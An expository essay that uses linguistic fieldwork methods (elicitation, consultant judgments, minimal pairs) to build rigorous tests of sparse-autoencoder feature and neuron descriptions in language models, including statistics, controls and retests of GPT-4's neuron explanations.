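Sauerland (2014), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (and Ordinary Ones Require Ordinary Evidence)*, points out that no starting hypothesis is neutral either. A linguist who assumes that a language lacks a distinction until tests prove otherwise will sometimes make it seem more exotic than it is, while one who assumes that it resembles a well-studied language will sometimes make it seem too European. Sauerland considers the second error less dangerous and would put the heavier burden of proof on claims of difference. Aikhenvald objects largely to that second error, so the two disagree about which error is more dangerous.

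Most manuals recommend both texts and elicitation but differ on the order. Chelliah and de Reuse, in a 2011 handbook that Balykova quotes, expect a lot of elicitation at first and mostly texts by the end. Dixon starts with texts and observation, then uses elicitation to fill gaps and check generalisations. Matthewson also values text collections and objects only to relying on them alone. Texts can contain a construction the linguist would never have thought to ask about, and the linguist can then question speakers to find out where they stop accepting it.

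### A task that seemed to correct the speaker

Elicitation can go wrong even with experienced consultants. Sardinha's *The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks* (2022) describes a case from Kwak'wala, a language of coastal British Columbia. Kwak'wala marks some objects with an *instrumental* ending and others with an *accusative* one, and Sardinha wanted to know how the choice affects meaning. In 2016, four speakers in their seventies and eighties each heard a context, translated an English sentence, and then judged the translation with the other ending.

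Erlewine teaches this loop, and it can work well. One speaker translated "Katie is putting the hat away" with "hat" in the accusative. When Sardinha changed the ending to the instrumental, the speaker replied, "You're using the hat to put the hat away." The reply shows both that the altered sentence is wrong for the context and what it would mean.

Two of the four speakers accepted some altered sentences and rejected others, in line with their own speech. The other two came to accept nearly all of them. For example, they accepted the accusative with a verb meaning "afraid", although Sardinha had never heard either of them use it that way. One first rejected an altered sentence but added that other people might differ. Later in the same session, she praised the altered versions over her own: "Not mine. I always forget a little something." The other said she used the accusative too much and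 wanted to use the instrumental more.

Sardinha's explanation is that the task seemed to imply a correction. The linguist responded to whatever the consultant said with something slightly different, and the consultants knew that Sardinha also worked with other speakers. They could reasonably conclude that their own sentences were wrong. All four had worked with Sardinha for at least five years and had done both halves of the task before, so inexperience was not the cause.

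The explanation rests on comments from two people, and Sardinha didn't run a controlled comparison. But it accounts for the gradual change within one session, which a simple dialect difference would not. The speakers' unprompted sentences were also needed to spot the problem, since the judgments alone might have suggested that both endings were nearly always possible.

Sardinha recommends telling consultants that the linguist changes their sentences and doesn't know whether the results are acceptable. Linguists can also avoid long runs of the task, or collect translations and judgments in separate sessions, though separating them takes almost twice as long. Sardinha stopped using the combined task with the two affected speakers, so it is unknown whether a better explanation would have restored their confidence.

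### Translations that are not equivalent

Deal's *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2015) calls the two assumptions introduced earlier, equal meaning in translation and equal judgments across languages, highly useful. But it warns against following them blindly, because languages differ in what is possible and practical to say in them.

Speakers of Nez Perce, an Indigenous language of the north-western United States, may translate the same sentence with the modal suffix *o'qa*, in the same context, into English as either a possibility or a necessity. The two English sentences differ in meaning, so at least one translation does not keep the original meaning exactly. On one analysis, *o'qa* expresses only possibility, and speakers also use it for necessity because Nez Perce has no stronger word to contrast with it.

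The second assumption fails here too. "May" sounds too weak to English speakers when "must" is true, but Nez Perce speakers have no such reason to reject *o'qa*. So two words can have the same basic meaning but get different judgments in the same context. The remedy is a further test, such as the negation test described earlier.

Sometimes the linguist can use the translation as part of the test. Abramovitz and Močnik, in *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork* (2023), studied a verb in Koryak, a language of the Russian Far East, that can mean "say", "think", "hope" or "fear", among other things. Their consultants seemed uncomfortable judging sentences in context, so the linguists described a situation, gave a Koryak sentence and a more specific Russian one, and asked whether the Koryak sentence could express the same "thought" as the Russian one. When they asked about the same "meaning",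 consultants tended to translate word for word.

The Russian sentence might encourage people to say yes. Abramovitz and Močnik answer that consultants consistently rejected some readings, including "know" and "imagine". They also have evidence that doesn't depend on matching: the Koryak verb can describe somebody who allows that it is raining and also allows that it isn't, but the same sentence sounds contradictory with the Koryak verb for "believe".

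### Rejections with another cause

In an example Matthewson got from a reviewer, a Hausa speaker rejected a well-formed sentence meaning "Audu is cooking beans". When the linguist asked why, the speaker explained that Audu is a man's name and men don't cook. Without the explanation, a linguist testing the verb form might have recorded a grammatical error. Replacing Audu with a woman's name would have been a simple check.

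Bohnemeyer describes a less obvious case from Yucatec, a Mayan language of Mexico. The test was meant to show whether a verb describes an action with a built-in endpoint. Somebody who is interrupted while pushing a cart has still pushed a cart, but somebody who is interrupted while drawing a circle hasn't necessarily drawn one. Bohnemeyer told consultants that Pedro was singing when Pablo interfered and Pedro stopped, then asked whether Pedro had sung. Most consultants said no, even though singing seems to be like pushing a cart. They answered this way because they normally understood this verb form as "sing a song", and Pedro hadn't finished the song.

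The consultants had answered correctly, but about a different action from the one the linguist had in mind. Bohnemeyer concludes that an answer is evidence only if the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and the sentence, and what the speaker meant by the answer.

A speaker's free comments can show why she rejects a sentence, which a score such as 2 out of 7 does not. Matthewson and colleagues tested two ways of talking about the future in Gitksan, another language of British Columbia, using a warning about a bomb that explodes if somebody opens a door. The consultant accepted one form but rejected the other because, she explained, it would mean that the bomb was certain to explode at some point whether or not anybody touched the door.

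Comments have their own risk, because the linguist must decide whether "I've never heard that" counts as a rejection. Matthewson prefers free answers, partly because the consultants are elders and a rating scale would be inappropriate. Other linguists quoted in the paper see advantages in a fixed choice such as "good" or "bad", which leaves less room for the linguist's bias and still lets the consultant comment afterwards.

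### Speakers who disagree

Speakers may also disagree because their grammars differ. Bohnemeyer shows how two Mexican Spanish speakers described the same pictures of objects in various positions. Only one used *sobre* ("on" or "above") for any of them. A study with only one of these speakers would have given a different map of Spanish prepositions. But a different researcher questioned each speaker, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked.

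The semanticist Judith Tonhauser typically collects about five pieces of data from three to five speakers for each hypothesis, and usually reports only hypotheses on which all the answers agree. Random answers would rarely meet this standard. If three speakers each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that all fifteen answers would match the prediction is 1 in 32,768. But the rule does little to prevent mistakes that affect every speaker, such as those caused by a misleading context or a task that encourages agreement.

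Matthewson says that fieldworkers with messy data refine the test, report the variation, or don't write about the topic. Readers therefore see few of the questions on which speakers disagreed. Matthewson recommends repeating each test with new words, on another day and, if possible, with another speaker, and reporting how many people supported each generalisation. This is difficult for languages with few speakers, such as St'át'imcets, which had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018.

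### Whether informal judgments hold up

A more general criticism came from experimental psychology in 2013, when Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko argued that the usual methods in syntax and semantics don't allow proper tests of hypotheses. They mainly criticized linguists who rely on their own judgments. They asked for many participants who don't know the hypothesis, many different sentences, unrelated sentences to disguise the purpose, and a varied order of presentation. These standards would also exclude most fieldwork. Gibson and Fedorenko made an exception for languages whose speakers are hard to reach, but considered conclusions from such data weaker and more speculative.

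The best evidence on the other side comes from large replications in English. Also in 2013, Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida took a random sample of 148 contrasts, each between a better and a worse type of sentence, published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. They tested these on 936 people recruited without regard to linguistic training, using two kinds of rating and a task in which participants chose the better of two sentences. The formal results agreed with the published judgments about 95% of the time, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. An earlier study by Sprouse and Almeida tested 469 judgments from a syntax textbook on 440 people, and its results disagreed with at most 2% of them.

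In the journal sample, a disagreement could mean that the experiment found no reliable difference between the sentences, or that participants preferred the one the linguist had marked as worse. Neither result alone shows which method was wrong. The published judgment may be mistaken, or the experiment may have missed a small difference or used sentences that are odd for some other reason.

These figures make it hard to argue that informal judgments are generally unreliable, at least for published contrasts in English syntax. They are weaker evidence about fieldwork. Many linguists speak English and can notice a doubtful example before or after publication, but few readers can check a sentence in St'át'imcets. Judgments about meaning also depend on the context the linguist supplies, which is another possible source of error.

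Larger experiments don't always solve this. Matthewson cites experiments by Carla Bombi and Joseph De Veaugh-Geiss on Akan, a language of Ghana. The experiments used methods that had worked for European languages, but the results conflicted with those of small-scale fieldwork. The researchers suspected that the experiments were at fault, because participants were unfamiliar with parts of the procedure, spelling varied, and many people spoke several languages. The fieldwork results matched expectations based on other languages, but that alone doesn't prove them right, since Akan could differ from those languages.

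Sauerland argues that the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. People check for their passport several times before a flight but may not check for a toothbrush, because forgetting the passport is much worse. By the same reasoning, a surprising claim about a language needs several kinds of evidence, while an ordinary one doesn't. A reviewer of Matthewson's paper suggests that if the first three to five speakers immediately accept an evidential on a noun phrase, there is little point in paying for a large experiment to test whether it is possible.

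## Turning the elicitation procedure into a test of a feature

The linguists' procedure needs few changes when a language model replaces the speaker. The researcher runs the model on both members of a minimal pair and records the feature's activations instead of a speaker's judgments. The top-activating examples serve the same purpose as translations, since they supply a first guess at the feature's meaning and some texts on which it is active. The researcher also controls the context, because it consists of the words before the token.

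### Where the likeness fails

A consultant can reject a sentence as ungrammatical, but a feature's activation of zero doesn't show that anything is wrong with the sentence, because most features are inactive on nearly all text. A model could have features that respond to grammatical errors, but Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, found none that worked for all the kinds of error they tested.

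Consultants often answer yes or no, whereas activations come in degrees. The researcher has to decide, preferably beforehand, how large a difference counts.

Consultants can also tire or lose confidence, and some of Sardinha's changed their answers during a session. A model that starts afresh on each text gives the same activation every time, so repeating a sentence is pointless and the researcher has to write new ones. The Hausa speaker could say what was wrong with the sentence about Audu, but with a feature the researcher can only find the reason by testing more pairs.

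The most troublesome difference is that a feature may not correspond to any single category. SAE training rewards having few active features, which can cause a feature to miss some members of a category it otherwise tracks. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that is active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A more specific feature responds to "short" and also carries the information about its first letter, so the SAE needs one active feature there instead of two. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. It is hard to predict which tokens a feature will miss. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that responds to 95% of tokens starting with "s" and misses an arbitrary 5%.

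A feature can miss examples of its category for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-* that a first-letter feature had missed, and found that absorption by another feature accounted for only one of them. The paper's explanation is that the model encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly. A category can also be spread over several directions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes a shared tense subspace that contains a different direction for each tense.

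For the researcher, this means that a missing activation is weaker evidence against a description than an activation the description did not predict.

### The test and its statistic

Let *a*(*x*) be the feature's activation on a text *x*. A text has many tokens, so the researcher must choose how to combine their activations into one number. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the highest activation in the text. That works when the relevant word could be anywhere, but a word that both texts share can hide the difference. If "committee" already produces an activation of 9 in both, a rise from 0 to 6 at the verb won't change the maximum. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the effect. In a text of twelve tokens, the same rise moves the average by only 0.5. When the hypothesis is about a particular word, it is often better to measure at that word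 and the ones after it. In a model that processes text from left to right, activations are identical before the first changed token, so any difference must arise at that token or later.

A hypothesis *h* predicts high or low activation for any text. We can write this as *h*(*x*) = 1 or *h*(*x*) = 0. In a *test pair*, the texts *x*<sup>+</sup> and *x*<sup>−</sup> differ only in the property that *h* names, so *h* predicts high activation for one and low activation for the other. In a *control pair*, they differ in something that *h* ignores, so *h* makes the same prediction for both. For *n* pairs, the statistic is the average difference:

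$$d_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences, and SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. The hypothesis passes if the average is clearly above zero on the test pairs and close to zero on the control pairs. Hardy and Padó use nearly the same quantity to search for features. They subtract each feature's activation on the grammatical sentence from its activation on the ungrammatical one, average over all tokens and pairs, and select the features with the largest averages.

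Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra also holds for one feature on two versions of a text:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(a^+) + \mathrm{Var}(a^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a^+, a^-)$$

Suppose activations on each version have a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between versions is 0.8. The variance of the difference is then 9 + 9 − 14.4 = 3.6, compared with 18 for unrelated texts, so the researcher needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. Pairing improves precision most for control pairs, because both members can activate the feature. If the feature is at zero on every *x*<sup>−</sup>, the covariance is zero and pairing adds no precision, though it still rules out other explanations.

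"Close to zero" needs a definition, because a small test can miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests for changes in a model's behaviour, uses bounds fixed in advance and a trial run on a comparison with no true difference. Someone testing a feature could define "close to zero" as less than a tenth of the average on the test pairs, and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that range.

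Without controls, even a perfect score can be misleading. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) examined *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes were used to distinguish direct causatives, such as "Larry stopped the car", from roundabout ones, such as "Larry caused the car to stop", which suggest that something unusual happened. They were 100% accurate at two of the five layers tested. The controls were sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have a similar structure but don't suggest anything unusual. A probe specific to causatives should have performed at chance on these controls, but accuracy was between 87.5 and 97.5%. The probes had mostly learned to distinguish simple sentences from sentences with an embedded clause.

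### Crossed designs

When two properties could each affect a feature's activation, a researcher can use a *crossed*, or two-by-two, design to test all four combinations and find out whether the feature needs one particular property, either one, or both.

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) used this design on an older type of language model. In "I know what the lion attacked in the desert", the word "what" stands for the missing object of "attacked", and linguists call the empty place a gap. The study crossed the presence of a question word with the presence of a gap and measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. A question word should make a gap less surprising and the absence of a gap more surprising. The study combined both effects in one number, the *interaction*, which is a difference between two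 differences:

$$(S_{\text{what, no gap}} - S_{\text{that, no gap}}) - (S_{\text{what, gap}} - S_{\text{that, gap}})$$

A positive value indicates that the model connects question words with gaps. But *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that nearly all of the value may come from one of the two differences, and reports them separately. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) also reports them separately, for GPT-2. Over 33 sets of sentences, a question word lowered surprisal by 3.50 bits on average where a simple gap required it, and raised surprisal by 1.32 bits in one of the contexts where it made the sentence ungrammatical.

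Suppose a researcher wants to separate a past-tense verb's effect on a feature from that of a past-time expression. *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences in three tenses, with and without time adverbs. For example, "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation" also appears with "Yesterday" in front. The sentences without adverbs isolate the verb. But the adverb always matches the tense in the paper's examples, so they can't isolate the adverb. That would take a past-time adverb with a present-tense verb, as in "Yesterday, we lack", which is odd English.

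The sentence "The guests from last week walked home" avoids the problem because both "walked" and "walk" are grammatical in it, whether the guests are from "last week" or "next door". The table gives the highest activation in each sentence for four imaginary features. The last column is the effect of the verb after "last week" minus its effect after "next door".

| The feature responds to | last week, walked | last week, walk | next door, walked | next door, walk | Interaction |
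|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the past verb | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "last week" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| only both together | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 |

The threshold in an SAE can produce a false interaction. Suppose the verb and "last week" each add 3 to the encoder's sum, and the feature's constant subtracts 5. With both present the sum is 1, and with only one it is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The feature would appear to depend on the combination, although each part contributes the same amount with or without the other. Comparing the sums before ReLU as well avoids this mistake.

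A *TopK* SAE keeps only a fixed number of the highest activations at each token, so a feature may fall to zero because other features rose. The feature's activation before the cut shows whether this happened.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A feature is active on passages such as "The committee rejected the proposal last year, and the chairman resigned", and an explainer model describes it as "past events". At least four hypotheses fit the examples:

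- **Past meaning:** the verb reports something that happened earlier.
- **Suffix:** the feature responds to words with the ending *-ed*.
- **Time adverbials:** it responds to expressions such as "yesterday" and "last year".
- **Narrative style:** it responds to storytelling, whatever the tense.

For each pair below, the table gives the predicted activation of the first member compared with the second.

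| Pair | Past meaning | Suffix | Time adverbials | Narrative style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She walked home / She walks home | higher | higher | same | same |
| She went home / She goes home | higher | same | same | same |
| She likes the painted door / She likes the green door | same | higher | same | same |
| The guests from last week walk home / The guests from next door walk home | same | same | higher | same |
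| "The door opens slowly" in a present-tense story / in a manual | same | same | same | higher |

The last pair is not strictly minimal, because changing one word cannot turn a manual into a story. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) notes that some constructions have no close minimal pair. A partial solution is to keep one sentence fixed, change what comes before it, and measure the feature only on the fixed sentence, much as linguists ask speakers about one sentence in two contexts.

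Suppose the feature's activation is 7.8 with "walked" and 0.3 with "walks". The adverbials and the style are the same in both sentences, so neither can explain the difference.

Next, the feature's activation is 0.4 on "went" and 0.2 on "goes". This is evidence against the past-meaning hypothesis, which predicted a large difference, but absorption could explain the result. A more specific feature may respond to "went" and represent its past meaning instead. The researcher can check this by testing "took", "saw", "kept" and "ran". Absorption is a reasonable explanation if the feature is inactive on only one of these verbs, but the past-meaning hypothesis is hard to defend if it is inactive on all of them.

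Finally, "painted" gives 7.1 and "green" gives 0, which the suffix hypothesis predicted and the past-meaning hypothesis didn't. Absorption can't explain this result, because it only removes activations from a general feature. However, "painted" still implies a past event, since someone painted the door. "Talented pianist" and "brilliant pianist" make a better pair because "talented" has the ending but doesn't describe the result of an event.

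The surviving hypothesis still has alternatives. The feature may respond to the letters "ed" at the end of any word, which the researcher can test with "the red door" and "the green door". Or it may respond only to some words with the suffix. Similar questions arise with real tense features. Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected English tense features in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and found that they were associated with words such as "did", "does" and "will". A feature associated with "did" may represent the past tense or only that one word.

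### How many pairs a researcher needs

If every pair has a clear outcome, "difference" or "no difference", then *k* pairs have at most 2<sup>k</sup> possible patterns of outcomes. Each hypothesis predicts one pattern, and the pairs can't separate hypotheses that predict the same pattern. So *k* pairs can separate at most 2<sup>k</sup> hypotheses, which is 1,024 for ten pairs.

Most sets of pairs do worse than this. The pairs with "walked" and "went" separate past meaning from the suffix, but they can't separate the other two hypotheses, which both predict no difference on either pair. A less minimal pair would be more efficient. "She went home yesterday" and "She goes home today" differ in past meaning and in the adverbial, but not in the suffix or the style. Together with "walked" and "walks", this pair gives each of the four hypotheses a different pattern of predicted results. However,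 a difference on the "yesterday" pair doesn't by itself show which of the two changes caused it.

Outcomes can also be wrong, because of absorption or a badly chosen sentence. Suppose each pair gives the wrong outcome 10% of the time, and two rivals predict opposite outcomes. If the first rival is true, the outcome matches its prediction with probability 0.9. If the second is true, the same outcome occurs with probability 0.1. Each independent pair that favours the first rival therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each pair that favours the second divides them by 9. After *r* outcomes for the first rival and *w* for the second:

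$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 9^{\,r-w}$$

Two favourable pairs multiply the odds by 81, so a hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 20 becomes about four times as likely as its rival. With an error rate of 30%, each pair would multiply the odds by only 2.3, and the researcher would need six favourable pairs in a row, instead of three, to turn even odds into at least 100 to 1. Pairs for which both hypotheses predict the same outcome leave the odds unchanged, however many the researcher uses.

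### Pairs that share a sentence

This calculation works only if the errors are independent, and the errors in ten pairs built on "She … home" are not. If the feature responds to "home", or if the short sentence keeps it below its threshold, all ten results may be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, the ten pairs provide only as much evidence as one and multiply the odds by 9 instead of by 9<sup>10</sup>, about 3.5 billion.

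The standard error has the same problem. If there are *m* pairs per frame and their differences have a correlation of ρ, then *n* pairs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten frames, ten pairs per frame and a correlation of 0.5, 100 pairs are worth about 18. Miller measured the effect in ordinary tests of language models. In DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, while a calculation that treated the questions as independent gave 0.44. In MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into many languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86 percentage points.

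The remedy is to treat each frame as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading cues in text classifiers, removes duplicates that come from the same original text before running a paired test.

More varied sentences are better still. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses seven constructions with gaps and several question words, so that a mechanism tied to "who" alone can't explain the result. It also has a control construction in which the model must recall a fact, to separate grammar from unrelated factors such as the distance between words.

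### Token splits, length and position

A model receives text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. It may have one token for "painted" but split "bearded" into "beard" and "ed". A feature for a separate "ed" token would respond to "bearded" but not "painted", and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it distinguishes two kinds of adjective. Checking how the model splits each sentence takes little effort. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, replaced some of the material in 48 sentences from an earlier study to avoid such problems. If no suitable one-token word exists, the researcher can use the feature's highest activation over all the word's tokens.

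A pair may also differ in length. "She did walk home" has one more word than "She walks home", which shifts the position of every word after it. A control pair such as "She also walks home" and "She walks home" shows how much an extra word matters. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) had to compare clauses with and without "to". One of its experiments keeps the sentence fixed and injects the contrasting signal into the model, so length and word frequency can't cause the effect. But cues from the sentence's own words still compete with the injected signal, so finding no effect in that experiment doesn't count against the hypothesis.

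Position matters most at the start of a text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the very large values that many models produce at a few positions. They found 62 features in Llama-3.1-8B that are active almost exclusively at the first token. If the critical word comes first in one sentence and third in the other, a difference in the feature's activation may have nothing to do with the word. Both sentences in a pair should therefore start with the same few words and have the critical word at the same position. Leaving the first token out of the analysis removes most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B.

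### Sentences unlike real text

Familiar phrases are another possible confound, since "walked home" may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. Tests of subject–verb agreement deal with this by using nonsensical combinations, such as "the spoon near the rivers sings", which the model can't have memorised. But nonsense is unlike the text the model normally runs on, so the results may not apply to ordinary text. Aikhenvald made a similar complaint about elicited sentences.

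Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading unusual text can be. They tested English–German translation systems for two errors that the systems hardly ever make: replacing nouns with the vague word *Ding* ("thing"), and using the genitive after prepositions that take the dative. For each error, they took correct German translations, made a second version of each with the error, and checked which version the system gave the higher probability.

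A small system trained to imitate a larger one preferred the wrong genitive in 8.8% of pairs when people had written the correct translations, but in only 0.4% when the correct translations came from commercial translation systems. The system almost never makes this error in its own translations, so the higher figure is misleading. Machine translations are closer to what the system would have written itself. Vamvas and Sennrich measured this closeness as the difference in average log-probability per token between the system's own translation and the member of the pair it preferred. For the genitive pairs, the difference was 2.7 with human translations and 1.1 with machine translations.

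Some errors remained with machine-written pairs. Translation systems do sometimes omit a clause, and the small system still scored the version with the omission higher in 13.7% of these pairs, compared with 28.7% of the human-written ones. Vamvas and Sennrich also dropped machine translations that they couldn't check automatically, which shrank the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635. They recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will normally produce, and consider human-written ones useful for testing how it handles unusual input.

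Their results concern output probabilities, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with activations. But the remedies are easy to adapt. The researcher can start from a real passage on which the feature is active, change one word, and check that the model assigns both versions about the same probability. It also helps to test a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, such as that the feature tracks sentences with an even number of words. If the false hypothesis passes about as often as the serious ones, something is wrong with the sentences or the statistics.

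### What a passed test supports

Lamsiyah and colleagues set their standard for descriptions as part of a wider scheme for grading the evidence for four kinds of claim about a feature. Each kind of claim needs its own tests.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions on unseen texts, with and without the property | Tests with near misses and counterexamples that also separate the feature from similar ones |
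| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | Tests on other kinds of data, with equal supervision and checks for confounds |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Features active together, or uncontrolled changes in behaviour | An intervention with the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, checks for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
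| The feature can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Comparison with equally tuned methods, and tests of robustness and persistence |

Minimal pairs mainly support the first claim. Even for that claim, the strongest grade requires comparing the feature with others. An SAE may contain several features that respond to "walked" and not to "walks", and a description that fits all of them doesn't identify any one. The researcher can check for this by running the same pairs on features with similar directions or descriptions.

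Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In an example from the survey, a model represents text A as the three numbers (2, 0, 1) and text B as (0, 0, 0), and its output is the sum of the last two numbers. A feature that reads the first number separates A from B, but the output doesn't depend on that number.

Intervention doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. Suppose a feature depends on the first two numbers together, and a researcher copies its value from A to B. This changes B to (1, 1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, just as for A. The feature seems to be the cause, but the output rose because the intervention changed the second number, which is normally zero for both texts. The model normally produces the output through the third number, which the intervention didn't change.

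## Neuron and feature descriptions retested with opposites and near misses

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested some of GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 neurons on new sentences. They took each description literally, to mean that the neuron is active on every text that fits the description and on no others. The error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still applies.

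### Two ways for a description to be wrong

Let *E* be a description, [*E*] the set of strings that fit it, and *Q* a collection of test strings. The claim about a neuron with activation *a*(*q*) is then

$$a(q) > 0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ q \in [E], \quad \text{for every } q \text{ in } Q$$

A *Type I error* occurs when a string fits the description but the neuron is inactive, and a *Type II error* occurs when the neuron is active on a string that doesn't fit. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", inactivity on "2001" is a Type I error and activity on "pizza" is a Type II error.

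Huang and colleagues built a separate set of sentences for each kind of error. To find Type I errors, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and had it write a sentence around each one. To find Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 which ones fit the description. For "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" from a list of 20 that also included "grandchildren" and "narrow". The team checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it receives tokens instead of letters, so the team used a simple program for descriptions about spelling.

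They tested 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fitted its description (the *precision*), and only 50% of the sentences that activated it fitted the description (the *recall*). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Precision was 78% for descriptions of a word's form and 62% for the others. Recall is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of test sentences and counts even very weak activations.

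OpenAI's scoring could easily miss such errors. It used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

So the description would usually get a perfect score. In a test where half the fitting sentences contain "2001", its precision would be 0.5. Across the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score was almost uncorrelated with the F1 score (−0.1). But all 300 had high OpenAI scores, so there was little variation to compare with F1.

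### Replacing adjectives with their opposites

GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote sentences that fitted this description, then replaced each adjective with its opposite. For example, "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" became "The pandemic had a drastic impact on the economy", and a "minor turning point" became a "major" one. They measured the neuron's activation at the adjective. If the description were right, the neuron would have been inactive on the opposites, but its activations were about as high on "drastic" and "major" as on the original words.

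Opposites make good test pairs because they usually fit the same sentence and reverse exactly the property that the description names. Some of these pairs change other words too. In one pair, the news of an accident was either "inconsequential and didn't affect the whole community" or "grave and saddened the whole community". The extra changes come after the adjective, so they don't affect the activation there. In another pair, an art exhibition either "received no recognition and was mediocre" or "received recognition and was noteworthy". Here the word "no" comes before the adjective, so it could affect the activation.

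The results rule out smallness as the property the neuron tracks, but they don't identify the property. It may be the size of a change in either direction. These pairs can't test that idea because both members of nearly every pair contain an adjective of size or importance. A sentence about a "regional impact" could test it, because "regional" fits in the same place but doesn't describe the impact's size.

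Among 100 descriptions with Type II errors, the team found at least six that involved opposites. For example, a neuron described as responding to "below" was also active on "above". More often, the neuron was active on a group of words that were related to each other but not to the description. Broadening a description, as from "small changes" to "changes of any size", would not help with a neuron like that, because it has at least two separate meanings.

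Sometimes the two kinds of error point to the same correction. One neuron described as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. The description left out the preposition. A crossed design with "on Thursday", "every Thursday", "on Facebook" and "using Facebook" would measure how much the neuron depends on each part.

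### Swapping the neurons' values

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. In one example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, copies a neuron's activation from that run into the 2023 run, and checks the output. If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001.

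They grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped a growing share of the neurons in a layer. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's confidence that the concept described them, by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens, or at random. Each task had 256 pairs of sentences. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's confidence did no better than random ones. The exception was numbers, where they did somewhat better.

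Choosing neurons by activation worked far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer contained the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons held it. Still, 20% of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They concluded that individual neurons may be the wrong unit to describe.

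### Choosing negatives that resemble the activating texts

SAE features are meant to be better units than neurons, but their descriptions have similar problems. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) think these descriptions are often too broad. When they score a description, they choose non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, instead of choosing them at random.

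*SAEExplainer* discusses a feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to web development instructions. Texts generated from that description did not activate it. The paper's explainer model narrowed the description to the programming language Dart and named objects such as "package:flutter". Texts generated from the new description activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia.

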